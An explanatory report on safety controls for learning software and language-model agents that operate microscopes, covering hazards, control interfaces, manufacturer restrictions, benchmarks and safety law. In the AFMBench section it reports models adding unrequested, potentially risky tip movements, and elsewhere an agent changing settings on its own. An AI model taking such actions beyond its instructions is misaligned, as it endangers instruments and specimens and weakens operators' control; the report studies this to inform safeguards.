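# Safety controls for machine-learning software that operates scientific instruments

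## How does software come to operate a microscope?

Microscopes that show single atoms are controlled by computer. An operator enters the voltages, the focus and the position of the specimen, and electronics apply these settings. Because the settings already go through a computer, a program can take over part of the operator's work, and some laboratories now let learning software do so. Learning software means any program that chooses instrument actions from data. It ranges from the simplest programs, which tune one or two settings, to the newest, which are language models that plan a whole experiment.

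A bad choice can ruin a probe, damage a machine worth millions of dollars or put people at risk. Safety controls are the rules, checks and devices meant to prevent such harm. In *Automated and Autonomous Experiment in Electron and Scanning Probe Microscopy* (2021), Kalinin, Ziatdinov and colleagues hoped for control divided into tiers by risk, instrument simulators, and tools that assess the risk of an experiment before it starts. The dangers these controls would have to guard against depend on what the instruments physically do and how commands reach them.

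### What moves, what carries voltage, what radiates

A scanning probe microscope images a surface by moving a sharp tip over it. In a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), the tip is a conducting wire, often tungsten, that is held roughly half a nanometre above the sample. A voltage between the two, usually a fraction of a volt, drives a tiny current of electrons across the gap. The current drops about tenfold when the gap widens by a tenth of a nanometre, so it is a very sensitive measure of height. As the tip sweeps the surface line by line, a feedback circuit raises and lowers it to keep the current steady, and the recorded heights form the image.

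A piezoelectric scanner, a ceramic part that changes length by a few nanometres per volt, makes the tip's fine movements. A coarse positioner brings the tip to the sample and, in many instruments, moves it sideways to fresh areas. When the gap between tip and sample is half a nanometre, a poor feedback setting or a coarse step in the wrong direction can drive the tip into the surface.

Operators of scanning tunneling microscopes sometimes fire a voltage pulse or push the tip gently into the sample on purpose. This is called tip conditioning, and it rearranges the last few atoms of the tip, which decide whether the image is sharp. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes pulses of 5 volts for a thousandth of a second, on a microscope that took its finished images at 0.1 volts. Because the same command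 can repair the tip or damage it, and nobody can tell beforehand which it will do, a simple list of forbidden actions is hard to write.

An atomic force microscope (AFM) carries its tip on the end of a cantilever, a flexible beam small enough to bend under the forces between tip and sample. A laser and a detector measure the bending, and feedback adjusts the height to keep the bending constant. In tapping mode, which is gentler and more common, the cantilever vibrates and the feedback keeps the size of the vibration constant. The target value, or setpoint, determines how hard the tip presses. Some AFM tips also conduct electricity. In piezoresponse force microscopy (PFM), an alternating voltage on the tip makes the material beneath it swell and shrink, and this motion shows how the material is electrically polarised.

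An electron microscope forms images with a beam of electrons, so it has no tip to crash into the specimen. In a transmission electron microscope (TEM), a gun accelerates electrons through roughly 100,000 to 300,000 volts, and magnetic lenses steer them down an evacuated column and through a specimen usually less than 100 nanometres thick. A scanning TEM (STEM) focuses the beam to a spot about the width of an atom, and coils sweep the spot across the specimen while detectors collect the electrons that pass through. The moving parts are a stage that shifts and tilts the specimen, apertures and detectors that slide in and out of the column, and the valves and airlock of the vacuum system. Air in parts that should be under vacuum can cause an electrical discharge that damages the gun. The beam alters many specimens while it images them, and the electrons also produce X-rays when they strike matter.

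### One command, from program to motor

When a program finds an interesting particle at the edge of an image and needs to move the stage to centre it, it first calls a function in a programming interface (API), the set of commands through which outside software can read or control an instrument. In *SPARSE* (2026), a framework for finding rare features with a scanning electron microscope, the function is move_stage(coordinates), with the coordinates in millimetres. Each laboratory connects that function to its own microscope's control software.

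NIMBUS is a control platform for microscopes from JEOL and Thermo Fisher Scientific. In *A common control and data layer for automated electron microscopy*, Lim, Pattison and colleagues (2026) ran it on one microscope from each manufacturer. NIMBUS treats a stage move as a single "capability", whether the request comes from a script, an algorithm or a language model. A manufacturer-specific driver translates the request and sends it over a private network link to a small server program on the microscope's own computer. The server then calls the manufacturer's interface.

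The software connects through a server because manufacturers' interfaces have to run on the microscope computer, which is often offline and often does not allow new software. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) reports that most of these interfaces are restricted further and load only inside the manufacturer's running application, so an outside program needs a bridge into that application to reach the microscope.

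From there the move command goes to the controller electronics, which drive the motor. *Modular multi-axis stepper motor driver with remote control for use in microscopy* (Fischer, Grass and Fischer, 2025) describes an open design for such a controller for ordinary microscope stages. The controller receives a short text command over a USB cable and turns a stepper motor, which rotates in small fixed increments. It also monitors switches at the ends of the stage's travel, detects a stalled motor and enforces limits in its own software, so it can stop a move that every layer above it allowed. If the stage has an encoder, a sensor that measures its actual position, the controller can correct the position. Without one, the controller can only estimate how far the stage has moved by counting steps.

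Some software controls a microscope without going through the manufacturer's application. Liu, Roccapriore and colleagues (2023), in *AEcroscoPy*, found that manufacturers' programs offered limited programming interfaces or none, so they built another route. Python commands change values in an acquisition program, which runs a reconfigurable chip. The chip feeds voltages into the microscope's controller, where they set the position of the probe. The arrangement worked with four makes of scanning probe microscope controller and one STEM system. It is a good solution for research, but it may bypass safety limits in the manufacturer's application, because a check protects only against commands that pass through the layer containing it.

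### Scripts, optimisers, policies and agents

Commands reach the microscope by much the same path whatever issues them. The difference is how much of the experiment a person has decided before the first command is sent.

A script fixes every command in advance. In one of their PFM experiments, Liu and colleagues wrote a list of drive voltages and setpoints, and the software applied each pair in turn, recording an image for each. Anyone could read the harshest combination off the list before the run. (A script of this kind does not use the data, so it is not learning software in the strict sense.) But knowing the commands does not mean knowing their effects. By the end of the run, the voltages and forces had shifted what the experiment was meant to measure, the boundary between two regions of the sample.

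An optimiser picks the next setting from the results so far. Bayesian optimisation is the usual method. From the measurements already made, a statistical model estimates, for every possible setting *x*, the expected result μ(*x*) and the uncertainty of that estimate σ(*x*). A formula called the acquisition function combines the two, in the simplest case as a weighted sum,

a(*x*) = c₁ μ(*x*) + c₂ σ(*x*),

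and the software measures next wherever a(*x*) is highest. A large c₁ favours settings that already look good, a large c₂ settings about which little is known. A person still supplies the goal and the permitted range, but the order of the measurements, and which corners of the range the instrument visits, now depend on the data. The corners matter. As Kalinin and colleagues point out, an optimiser that only seeks uncertainty tends to head for the edges of its range early on, because that is where it has the least information. Their remedy is a mask that pushes σ(*x*) to zero near the border. If someone has drawn the range a little too wide, an unmasked optimiser is likely to find that out sooner than a cautious operator would.

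A trained control policy goes further, since it chooses sequences of actions whose benefit may appear only many steps later. Reinforcement learning produces such policies by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good outcomes. One common version learns a value Q for each action *a* in each state *s*,

Q(*s*, *a*) = r + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′),

where r is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the state that follows, the maximum runs over the next actions *a*′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts what comes later. The policy then takes the action with the highest value. Kalinin and colleagues cite an early test on STM tip conditioning, with magnesium phthalocyanine molecules on silver, in which a policy of this type did about 28% better than choosing conditioning actions at random. They add that random choice is more or less how a human operator goes about it, so the bar was not a high one.

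People still choose the available actions here, but the rule for selecting among them is stored in a neural network's weights, where nobody can read it like a script. Training optimizes the network for the reward as written, which may not be what its designer meant. Kalinin and colleagues give the example of a policy rewarded for bringing impurity atoms in a crystal closer together, which might score very well by destroying the crystal around them.

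The last kind is the agent, a language model that plans steps, issues commands through software tools and reacts to the results. *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control* (Slautin, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) observes that optimisers usually work with an objective and a set of actions that someone else has specified. An agent, by contrast, can interpret a loosely worded goal and revise the plan halfway through. The STM agent that Cheng and colleagues built had four tools, for reading a parameter, setting it, ramping it gradually and triggering a named action. The software around the model checked each call against a list of capabilities that the operator had declared, executed it, took the relevant measurements and returned them to the model before it chose its next call.

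In one unattended run, the agent reshaped the tip with a feedback gain a tenth of what the operator had taught it to use. Later, when a new area turned out to be dirty, it lengthened its coarse steps by half. Nobody had specified either change in advance. The lower gain was gentler, but the agent could also have chosen a harsher setting, up to whatever limit the surrounding software imposed. Language models also make cruder errors. According to dos Reis and Dravid, the models regularly produce correctly formatted commands with impossible values, such as a stage tilt of 95 degrees or a negative exposure time.

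How much an agent widens the range of possible actions depends largely on its tools. Slautin and colleagues don't let their agent control the hardware directly. It can request a measurement near a boundary in the sample, or a larger voltage range after an inconclusive result, but ordinary algorithms calculate the tip coordinates and send commands within fixed limits. An agent that writes its own code using a manufacturer's full interface would control the instrument without those algorithms in between.

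Many of these tools are now offered to the model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and other major providers have since adopted. An MCP server gives the model a description of each tool and the format for calling it, then carries out the model's calls and returns the results. In dos Reis and Dravid's design, the server receives each call first and passes acceptable ones to an adapter, which communicates with the manufacturer's software. Their paper tests the design on a simulator, not on a real microscope.

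### The 2021 proposal

Kalinin and colleagues wrote before language-model agents had reached the laboratory, with optimisers and trained policies in mind. They called control of the instrument, rather than the algorithms, the "first and most significant bottleneck". Most commercial microscopes had largely closed control systems, and some functions were available only to a human operator. Kalinin and colleagues attributed this partly to caution about software faults and partly to the way manufacturers earn money from service. A small but growing number of manufacturers had begun to allow scripts or lower-level control.

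The long article covers the three remedies in a single sentence, which begins with "Hopefully". It does not say how many tiers there should be, how to assign an operation to one, or how to measure risk. Kalinin and colleagues pointed to cheap programmable boards such as the Arduino and the Raspberry Pi as evidence that such infrastructure was possible. These boards show that the electronics are affordable, but their cost was hardly the difficult part.

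Only the simulators get a fuller treatment, and there the argument rests on money and time.

| Instrument | Typical price in 2021 (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| Scanning probe microscope | 100,000 to 300,000 |
| Ultrahigh-vacuum scanning probe microscope | 1 to 2 million |
| STEM | 2 to 5 million |

Many of these microscopes belong to shared facilities with little time to spare for maintenance and upgrades, and repairs can be costly and take weeks. Kalinin and colleagues therefore thought it impractical to try out new control software on a working instrument, except perhaps on scanning probe microscopes that operate in open air. Simulators would let people make their mistakes without risking a real microscope, and could be as simple as a program that replays stored data at a realistic speed.

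Autonomous microscopy has advanced faster than Kalinin and his coauthors expected in 2021. They placed fully autonomous experiments in the distant future, if they were possible at all, because a microscopy experiment makes sense only against a background of physical knowledge. In 2026 Slautin and colleagues, including Kalinin, gave a PFM system one broad question about a ceramic, and the system chose where to measure, adjusted the voltages and decided when to stop. Cheng and colleagues' agent restored a deliberately spoiled STM tip in 71 minutes without any messages from people. Language models supplied much of the background knowledge that Kalinin and his coauthors had expected to come from people, before the tiers, simulators and risk tools were in general use.

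The rest of this report covers what goes wrong in practice when such software is in charge, why manufacturers restrict control of their instruments, and what access they have opened. It then covers how to sort operations by risk and check individual commands, what simulators and advance assessments can catch, how software can explore when nobody knows the safe range, and when a person's approval should be required. The last question is whether these measures together are enough to justify letting software control the instruments.

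## What can go wrong when learning software is in charge?

People also crash tips and burn camera sensors, but learning software often runs with nobody watching. Lim and colleagues observe that an experienced researcher catches many mistakes simply by being there. In an unattended run, the software has to catch them. The possible harms are damage to the instrument, damage to the specimen, danger to people, and invalid data that look valid. Invalid data may well be more common than broken hardware.

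### Damage to the instrument

The typical accident in a scanning probe microscope is a tip crash. The feedback circuit lifts the tip only after it senses a rise in the surface. If the tip moves sideways too fast, or the circuit reacts too slowly, the tip runs into the side of a bump. A coarse step towards the sample can be worse, because one step may be much longer than the gap between the tip and the sample. A crash blunts or bends the tip and often leaves debris on it.

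The delay caused by a damaged probe depends on whether the microscope operates in open air or in ultrahigh vacuum. In *Microscopy is All You Need*, Kalinin, Vasudevan and colleagues (2022) estimate that changing a probe in open air takes about ten minutes and can be automated. In ultrahigh vacuum it can take several days, because the new probe has to pass through an airlock without spoiling the vacuum. They add that damage to mechanical parts other than the probe "may be considerable".

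An electron microscope's stage can hit other parts of the instrument. In a scanning electron microscope, which images the surface of a solid specimen, the specimen sits a few millimetres below the pole piece, the metal end of the final lens. A Hitachi manual, listed on ManualsOnline as *3.5 Operation for Image Observation*, warns that a short gap or a steep tilt can bring the stage or specimen into contact with a detector and damage its sensor. Tilting a specimen of width *w* by an angle θ about its centre raises one edge by (*w*/2) sin θ, so a specimen 50 millimetres wide, tilted by 30 degrees, rises 12.5 millimetres on one side. With a gap of 10 millimetres, that tilt causes a collision, even though each setting may be reasonable on its own.

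The software may also have the wrong height. In a University of Louisville guide to a Thermo Fisher Scientific microscope, the user focuses on the specimen and then links the stage height to that focus. The distance then displayed applies to the part of the specimen used for focusing. If the surface is uneven, a higher part can strike the pole piece, so the guide tells users to focus on the highest point. If a program focused on a low spot and then moved sideways, nothing in its readings would show the risk of a collision.

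In a transmission electron microscope (TEM), the specimen sits inside the lens at the end of a thin rod called the holder. GlobalSino's *Damage of TEM Specimen Holder*, part of an online textbook, shows a double-tilt holder with a broken spring and two broken screws. Either the specimen was badly installed or someone pulled the holder out while it was still tilted. A repair normally costs $3,000 to $5,000. Software rarely removes a holder, but it can easily finish a run with the holder tilted, and the next person may pull it out in that position. Published prices for bigger repairs, such as fixing a damaged lens or detector, are hard to find.

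Too much beam can damage a camera. The risk is greatest when recording a diffraction pattern, an array of spots that shows how a crystal's atoms are arranged, because the lenses gather much of the beam into one central spot. According to *Acquiring counted electron diffraction data without a beam stop*, a note from the manufacturer Gatan, the company's K3 camera counts accurately up to 40 electrons per pixel per second and tolerates about 15,000. A beam of 250,000 electrons per second would exceed that limit if it landed on a patch of four pixels by four, because each pixel would get about 15,600. That beam has a current of only 0.04 picoamperes, far below what many experiments use.

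The sensor's safety depends on the beam's intensity. Limiting the exposure time would not help, because the camera reads out continuously and adds up many short exposures. In diffraction mode the camera can't measure the central spot accurately, so Gatan advises checking the total beam in imaging mode before switching. The damage is usually mild. Dark spots appear in later images, and a new dark reference (an image taken without the beam, which the software subtracts) removes them in most cases, at least for a while. If the camera detects an extremely intense beam, it blanks (deflects) the beam and retracts.

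Vacuum and high-voltage faults are potentially more serious. Stray air can cause discharges, and the pumps are delicate. A Hitachi manual, listed on ManualsLib as *To Avoid Serious Property Damage or Damage to the System*, describes a vacuum pump that has a rotor spinning at 90,000 revolutions per minute and that a shock might damage. Most of the manual's precautions concern work done by hand, such as replacing a filament, but software can still open valves at the wrong moment or change the voltage. Lim and colleagues leave vacuum cycles and high-voltage changes to people.

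### Damage to the specimen

Electrons break chemical bonds, heat the specimen and can knock atoms out of place. The usual measure of exposure is the dose, the number of electrons that strike each unit of area:

D = I t / (e A),

where I is the beam current, t the time, e the charge of one electron and A the area scanned. A beam of 50 picoamperes, scanned for ten seconds over a square 100 nanometres wide, gives about 310,000 electrons per square nanometre. Zooming in tenfold with the same beam and time multiplies the dose by a hundred. A program that zooms in for a better look is therefore taking a much larger risk with the specimen than its other settings suggest.

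Learning software tends to expose a specimen many times. It may focus by trying one setting after another, with an exposure at each, and an agent that repeats a scan to check its last action adds another full dose. The software may not be able to track the total dose. On the JEOL microscope that Lim and colleagues used, the control interface does not provide the dose at the specimen, and software can calculate it only if someone has measured the beam current separately. They also found that standard microscope interfaces set no time limit on a connection, so a program can wait indefinitely for a microscope that has stopped responding. If the beam is on, it keeps damaging the specimen during the wait.

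With a scanning probe microscope, the harm comes from the probe touching the sample. Even a tiny force creates high pressure because the contact area is so small. Ten billionths of a newton on a patch two nanometres in radius produces nearly 8,000 times atmospheric pressure, which is enough to scratch a polymer or tear a cell.

Some researchers want these effects. Kalinin and colleagues describe using the beam to remove single sulphur atoms from molybdenum disulphide in a chosen pattern. A dose that is intended in one experiment can ruin another, so no one can tell from the settings alone whether a command is harmful.

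### Danger to people

Electron microscopes can kill people, but the danger is mainly to those who open them. *Operating Instructions of the Laboratory and Technical Rooms* (2023), from ER-C, the electron microscopy centre at Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany, warns of lethal charges stored in the high-voltage components and forbids work on those components. It also covers X-rays, toxic beryllium in detectors and specimen holders, liquid nitrogen, and sulphur hexafluoride, an insulating gas in the high-voltage tank. Sulphur hexafluoride is heavier than air and can displace the oxygen in a room, which in Jülich is also a concern for the basement rooms below the microscopes.

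Steel panels, locked cabinets and shielding keep most of these dangers away from users, and learning software can't unlock the cabinets. *Radiation protection*, a set of guidelines from the Norwegian university NTNU, caps the dose rate at the microscope's surface at 5 microsieverts per hour. At that limit, a person touching the machine for 40 hours would receive about a month's worth of natural background radiation. NTNU requires a measurement every year, after servicing, and after significant changes to the instrument's settings.

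When an instrument runs unattended, its software may misinterpret a hardware fault. If the accelerating voltage fails, ER-C requires an immediate check of the gas pressure in the tank, because the failure may mean a leak. A program might record the same event as a failed image and try again.

The danger to people grows once software controls machines that move around a room. *Chemist Eye* (2025), a camera-based monitoring system from the University of Liverpool, lists collisions between robots and people, fires, and chemical spills among the new hazards of automated chemistry laboratories. Mobile robots carry lithium batteries, which can burn or explode if a fire reaches them, and existing fire detectors cannot steer the robots away. *PREVENT* (2025), a risk-assessment method for such robots, adds that the laser rangefinders and force sensors they usually carry do not detect small hazards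 such as a vial on the floor, a contaminated glove or a puddle. A robot may also drop a vial and carry on with its task. Microscopes with a fixed stage inside a closed column avoid nearly all of these hazards unless a robot loads the specimens.

### Invalid data that look valid

While testing their control platform, Lim and colleagues at first barred the software from operating the beam blanker, as a precaution. This restriction caused the microscope to acquire an image while the blanker was on. The image contained only noise, but the platform stored it exactly like a real one, and nothing in the record showed the difference.

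Their other examples are similar. If the microscope is in an imaging mode when a program asks for a diffraction pattern, the file is labelled as diffraction, and nobody can discover the mistake from the file afterwards. A spectrum recorded with the wrong probe size looks like a correct one. A microscope at Stanford has a detector that records X-ray spectra, which identify the elements in a specimen. The detector works properly through one of the manufacturer's interfaces, but through another it returns spectra with no counts. An agent unaware of the fault might conclude that there was nothing to detect.

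Cheng and colleagues note that if the tip of a scanning probe microscope ends in two points, it images everything twice, and the pairs can be mistaken for real features of the surface.

Learning software acts on wrong data straight away because it uses the result of one measurement to decide what to do next. A zero that means "not measured" can therefore send the whole experiment in the wrong direction. Control experiments can catch some of these mistakes. A Chinese news report by Zhang (张, 2026), *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, describes an agent from Google that designs molecules and tests them with a liquid-handling robot. In a screening of myoglobin, a protein, the agent seemed to have found a better molecule, but added controls showed that the molecule did not recognise the target at all. The agent then changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

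### Why microscopes might be a good place to learn

A year after the 2021 proposal, Kalinin and a somewhat different group argued in *Microscopy is All You Need* that microscopes are a comparatively safe place to develop learning software. They wrote for machine-learning researchers, many of them working on problems such as self-driving cars. The paper compares self-driving cars with microscopy item by item, matching an out-of-focus camera to an out-of-focus microscope, and a road collision to a tip crash or a specimen damaged by the beam. Methods proven on microscopes could later be used in robots and drones.

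They argue that a false finding from automated software should do about as much harm as one in ordinary research, because science already proceeds by trial and error and researchers will go on checking automated results by conventional methods for a long time. They add that a crash often means only replacing the instrument's probe. They make an exception for ultrahigh-vacuum systems, where changing a probe takes days, which has made STM users "highly conservative". To reduce the remaining risk, they recommend limiting the software to actions within safe tolerances and testing actions on digital twins, which are simulators matched to a particular instrument.

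Software errors are clearly less dangerous in microscopy than in driving, where they can kill a pedestrian rather than ruin a tip. But a microscope's owner needs to know how the software compares with a trained operator, and the paper gives no figures for that. The low risk also depends partly on safeguards that limit the software to safe actions. Somebody has to work out which actions are safe, and in 2022 most of that work had not been done.

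The part about wrong results has held up less well, because it assumes that people will have time to check. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, now works about a hundred times as fast as a human researcher. In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later corrected the paper. The checking did work, as Kalinin and colleagues had predicted, but only after publication, and outside researchers did much of it.

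### A hundred tasks on a real microscope

The best measurements of the errors language models make when operating a microscope come from AFMBench, a set of 100 tasks on a real atomic force microscope (AFM). Mandal, Soni and colleagues wrote the tasks by hand for *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (2025), 56 basic and 44 advanced. Some tasks required only a simple operation, while others required both taking an image and analysing it. For 66 of the tasks, the models had to use the part of the system that operates the microscope.

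In that system, called AILA, a language model acts as planner and passes each request to one of two agents. One runs the microscope by looking up the relevant instructions in the documentation, writing a short Python program and executing it through the manufacturer's interface. The other improves and analyses images. If a program fails, AILA returns the error to the model and lets it try again, up to 20 times.

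Four models each attempted every task three times, and a task counted as a success only if all three attempts succeeded. GPT-4o had the highest success rate, at 65%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 32.8%. Mandal and colleagues counted errors over all 300 individual attempts, so the error rates and success rates do not add up to 100%.

| Model | Attempts that failed | Most frequent error |
|---|---|---|
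| GPT-4o | 29% | Faulty code (21.7%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.6% | Task sent to the wrong agent (28.3%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.6% | Faulty code (32%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.6% | Faulty code (32%) |

The models were much better at single steps than at combining them. GPT-4o succeeded in 88.3% of the tasks that needed only the documentation, but in 23.3% of those that also needed image analysis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost matched it on documentation, with 85.3%, but did much worse than GPT-4o on nearly everything else. Claude had done better than GPT-4o on earlier written questions about materials science, so knowing the subject evidently did not make a model good at running the instrument. To rule out their own software as the cause of Claude's weaker results, the researchers tested it again with tools offered through MCP, and the results were similar.

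Most of these errors are inconvenient but not dangerous. A program that doesn't run can't move anything, and sending an image to the wrong agent only wastes time. A program that fails halfway can be more serious, because it may already have moved the tip. The more worrying errors are those in which the code runs without failing but does something nobody asked for.

When GPT-4o was told only to change the cantilever, it also moved the tip in ways the researchers considered potentially risky. Such movements can be risky because the laser usually has to be realigned after a cantilever change. Until then, the microscope can't properly measure how far the cantilever is bending, so its feedback can't reliably detect contact. In another case, the model was told to take an image and calculate the friction, and it again added actions of its own. Other models did similar things. Mandal and colleagues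 call this "sleepwalking" and suspect that the models were acting from memory instead of following the instructions. Sometimes the final answer was still correct, so a test of answers alone would have missed the problem.

GPT-4o failed to follow instructions in 17 of 300 attempts, or 5.7%. Not all of these failures put the hardware at risk, and the researchers describe no crash. They had also withheld the documentation for the most delicate operations, such as laser alignment. Still, at that rate, a laboratory that runs dozens of tasks a day would see such a failure almost daily.

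All four models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Much stronger models have since run microscopes. Cheng and colleagues, for example, used two 2026 models, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5, to restore STM tips without human help. Better models produce faulty code and misdirected tasks less often. Unrequested actions may persist, because they come from the same readiness to improvise that helps make an agent useful when an experiment does not go to plan.

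### Few published accidents

Laboratories have published very few reports of accidents involving learning software, and there seems to be no published case in which such software wrecked a microscope or injured someone. Most of the reported problems are interruptions. At the A-Lab, Sisson reports, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty supply of powder stops the work, and the robots can't always recover by themselves. A graduate student gets an alert in the middle of the night, logs in from bed, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem.

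Technical papers mention other mishaps in passing. Lim and colleagues added several of their safety rules only after minor problems had occurred on a real microscope. They list the rules in detail but say much less about the incidents.

The small number of reported incidents is mildly reassuring about severe damage, since a destroyed multimillion-dollar microscope would be difficult to keep quiet, but it is weak evidence about smaller damage. Nobody publishes how many hours learning software has spent in control, so there is no way to calculate an incident rate. People also have reasons not to report damage. Under Montana State University's *User Agreement* for a shared facility, anyone who breaks the rules and damages an instrument pays for the repair. If an instrument is left broken, the facility assumes that the last user did it, and that could be someone who went home and left software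 running the instrument overnight.

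## Why do manufacturers restrict software control, and what have they opened?

Microscope manufacturers rarely explain in public why they restrict access to parts of their instruments. Most published accounts come from researchers who wanted more access, so they describe the manufacturers' motives from the outside. Kalinin and colleagues named two motives, fear of software faults and income from service. Researchers have also documented a practical obstacle, which is that the computers running the instruments are offline. Warranty costs, liability and trade secrets probably matter too, but this is inferred from how the business works.

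### The manufacturers' case

A person using the manufacturer's control panel works slowly, watches a live image and cannot press buttons that the software has disabled. A programming interface removes most of that protection. The manufacturer then has to make every command safe in any order and at any speed, for programs its staff have never seen, on instruments whose holders, stages and detectors vary between customers.

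The stage of a TEM shows how hard that can be. The specimen sits in a gap of only 5 to 10 millimetres. *Mind the Gap* (Guinan, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) reports that the stage can often travel a few hundred micrometres when it is level, but only a few micrometres at a steep tilt, so no fixed pair of limits describes where it may go. It also reports that the stage's requested, reported and actual positions could all differ, and that the errors added up over a series of moves. A company that publishes a command for moving the stage is vouching for a mechanism whose designers assumed that someone would look at the screen and correct the position.

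Manufacturers may also restrict control to limit repair costs. If a service contract covers repairs, the manufacturer may end up paying for damage caused by a customer's program, because it is hard to tell from a bent holder who bent it. Service contracts also bring in money, which Kalinin and colleagues suspected was the motive. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive applies, since both would lead a company to keep low-level control with its own engineers.

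There is less evidence that manufacturers restrict control to protect trade secrets. They sell automatic focusing and lens correction as separate products, and Guinan and colleagues complain that the proprietary code can't be combined with anything else. An interface that gave control of the individual lenses would let customers write free substitutes and might show competitors how the originals work. That is a plausible reason for keeping the lower levels closed, but no manufacturer seems to have given it.

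The computers are probably offline because microscopes outlast the operating systems they came with. Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, and many microscopes that run on it have years of use left. An update might break control software that the manufacturer tested on only one version, so the safe course is to leave the system unchanged and disconnect it from the network. Being offline is a serious obstacle for most agents because their language models run on remote servers.

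Manufacturers have good reason to restrict commands whose safety depends on something the instrument can't sense, such as the height of an uneven specimen. Their case is much weaker for restricting software that only reads a pressure gauge or copies an image the microscope has already recorded.

### What closure costs researchers

Guinan and colleagues, who work mainly at American national laboratories, have spent most of a decade automating electron microscopes. They write that most microscope hardware "has not been designed with autonomy in mind", except for narrow uses that the manufacturer has chosen. What a program can do differs by manufacturer and instrument, and researchers write their own solutions even for fairly routine tasks.

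The complaint also applies to instruments other than microscopes. *UniLabOS* (2025), which proposes an operating system for automated laboratories, describes instruments that span several decades and connect through anything from old serial cables to private network protocols. A new device often needs its own driver and fragile code to connect it to the others. In *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026), Arco Bast, a researcher at the Janelia Research Campus, says that connecting the devices for a complicated experiment takes weeks.

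Laboratories also repeat each other's safety work. A laboratory that connects its own software has to work out its own safety limits, as Lim and colleagues had to for NIMBUS. The manufacturer already knows the clearances and tolerances, but the laboratory has to find them in manuals or by accident. Another laboratory with the same model of microscope may never hear what the first one learned.

A missing interface also doesn't reliably keep software out. Liu and colleagues fed voltages straight into their microscopes' controllers. *Model Hardware Standard*, an article from the Italian consultancy noze, describes how researchers at Carnegie Mellon University automated a plate reader (a device that measures the colour or glow of many small samples) that had no programming interface. Their software operated the on-screen window of the reader's program, as a person would. Workarounds like these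 are more fragile than an official interface and can lack its checks. If determined users are going to automate an instrument anyway, closing it may only shift the risk to workarounds that the manufacturer can't influence.

Manufacturers' restrictions on software control are only part of the reason automation has been slow. Guinan and colleagues also mention scientists' justified distrust of models whose reasoning they can't follow, and a shortage of training in data science and Python. They also blame their own field for asking manufacturers for brighter beams and faster cameras for years while neglecting stages that move reliably. They want customers to demand open access when buying instruments.

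### What is open, and on what terms

Thermo Fisher Scientific's older interface, TEM Scripting, runs on the microscope's own computer and lets a program read and set the stage, the main optical settings, the valves and the high voltage. Its newer product, AutoScript, works in Python. The specifications for AutoScript's TEM version list stage movement, apertures, vacuum state, column valves, and detector insertion and retraction. Direct control of the lens currents requires an optional licence, as does one of the more advanced imaging modes.

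This division follows physical risk only loosely. The ordinary list includes the column valves, which separate the gun from the rest of the column and could let in stray gas if opened at the wrong moment. Control of the lens currents costs extra, although a wrong current will usually just spoil the image. It can also concentrate the beam on a camera. The microscope's vacuum controller probably keeps the valves closed when the pressure is too high, which would make the valve command safe to offer. The restriction on lens currents seems to have more to do with price, expert support or protected know-how.

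Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Scripting Software License Agreement* reserves "exclusive right, title and interest" in the software for the company, but this is ordinary copyright language and weak evidence of secrecy. The company now encourages automation. It says its webinar *Scripting master class* will teach TEM users "how to practically use AI to create scripts", so it can hardly expect every command to come from an experienced programmer.

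The Japanese manufacturer JEOL offers a Python library, PyJEM, with modules for the lenses, stage, detectors, vacuum and high voltage. An offline version lets people write and test code away from the microscope. The German company SPECS has an interface for Nanonis, its widely used controller for scanning probe microscopes. Terms covering damage caused by a customer's program are hard to find for either PyJEM or the Nanonis interface.

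Nanonis is among the most open commercial systems. Any program that can send messages over a network can set the voltage, change the feedback, start a scan or drive the coarse positioner. The controller also has a function that pulls the tip back when a signal, such as the tunnelling current, passes a threshold, but a program can switch this function off through the same interface. Perhaps manufacturers of scanning probe microscopes allow this much control because the part most at risk is a tip that the user expects to replace.

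Gatan's cameras are mounted on other companies' electron microscopes, and its program DigitalMicrograph has a scripting language that can operate both the microscope and the camera. Customers have used it for years. Mitchell (2013), in *TEM Control*, published a script that displays a panel for moving and tilting the stage and changing the focus, magnification and beam. He wrote it because he disliked the manufacturer's buttons. He had tested it on only one model and accepts no responsibility for damage to equipment. If a stage hits something after a user presses one of his buttons, the fault might lie with the script, Gatan's program, the microscope's interface or the user, and companies have good reason to dislike that kind of dispute.

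### What safety law asks of the maker

Product-safety rules give manufacturers only limited grounds for restricting software control, because they mainly protect people, not parts such as tips and lenses. The main technical standard, IEC 61010-1, covers the safety of electrical equipment for measurement, control and laboratory use. It is formally voluntary, but in the EU it is the usual way to show that an instrument meets the law on electrical equipment, and test laboratories in the United States certify against a closely related version. The standard addresses electric shock, moving parts, fire, heat, radiation and escaping gas, among other hazards, and requires equipment to remain safe when any single part fails. It doesn't cover performance or reliability that doesn't affect safety, so a program that destroys a specimen without endangering anyone doesn't violate it.

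Shielding and door switches that work independently of an instrument's control software protect people no matter who or what sends the commands. Where a protection depends on software, the manufacturer may have to reassess the risk before giving outside programs access to it. That is a reason to restrict particular functions, but it hardly explains why an outside program shouldn't be able to record an image.

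EU Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It defines machinery broadly, as linked parts with a drive system and at least one part that moves, joined for a specific application. A robot that loads specimens clearly fits, and an instrument with a motorised stage may. The regulation excludes machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. The old directive had the same exclusion, and under the European Commission's guide to that directive, it covered equipment built for a particular research project but not machinery that stays in a laboratory for general research. The exclusion therefore probably covers a rig that a doctoral student builds for one study, but probably not a microscope from a catalogue.

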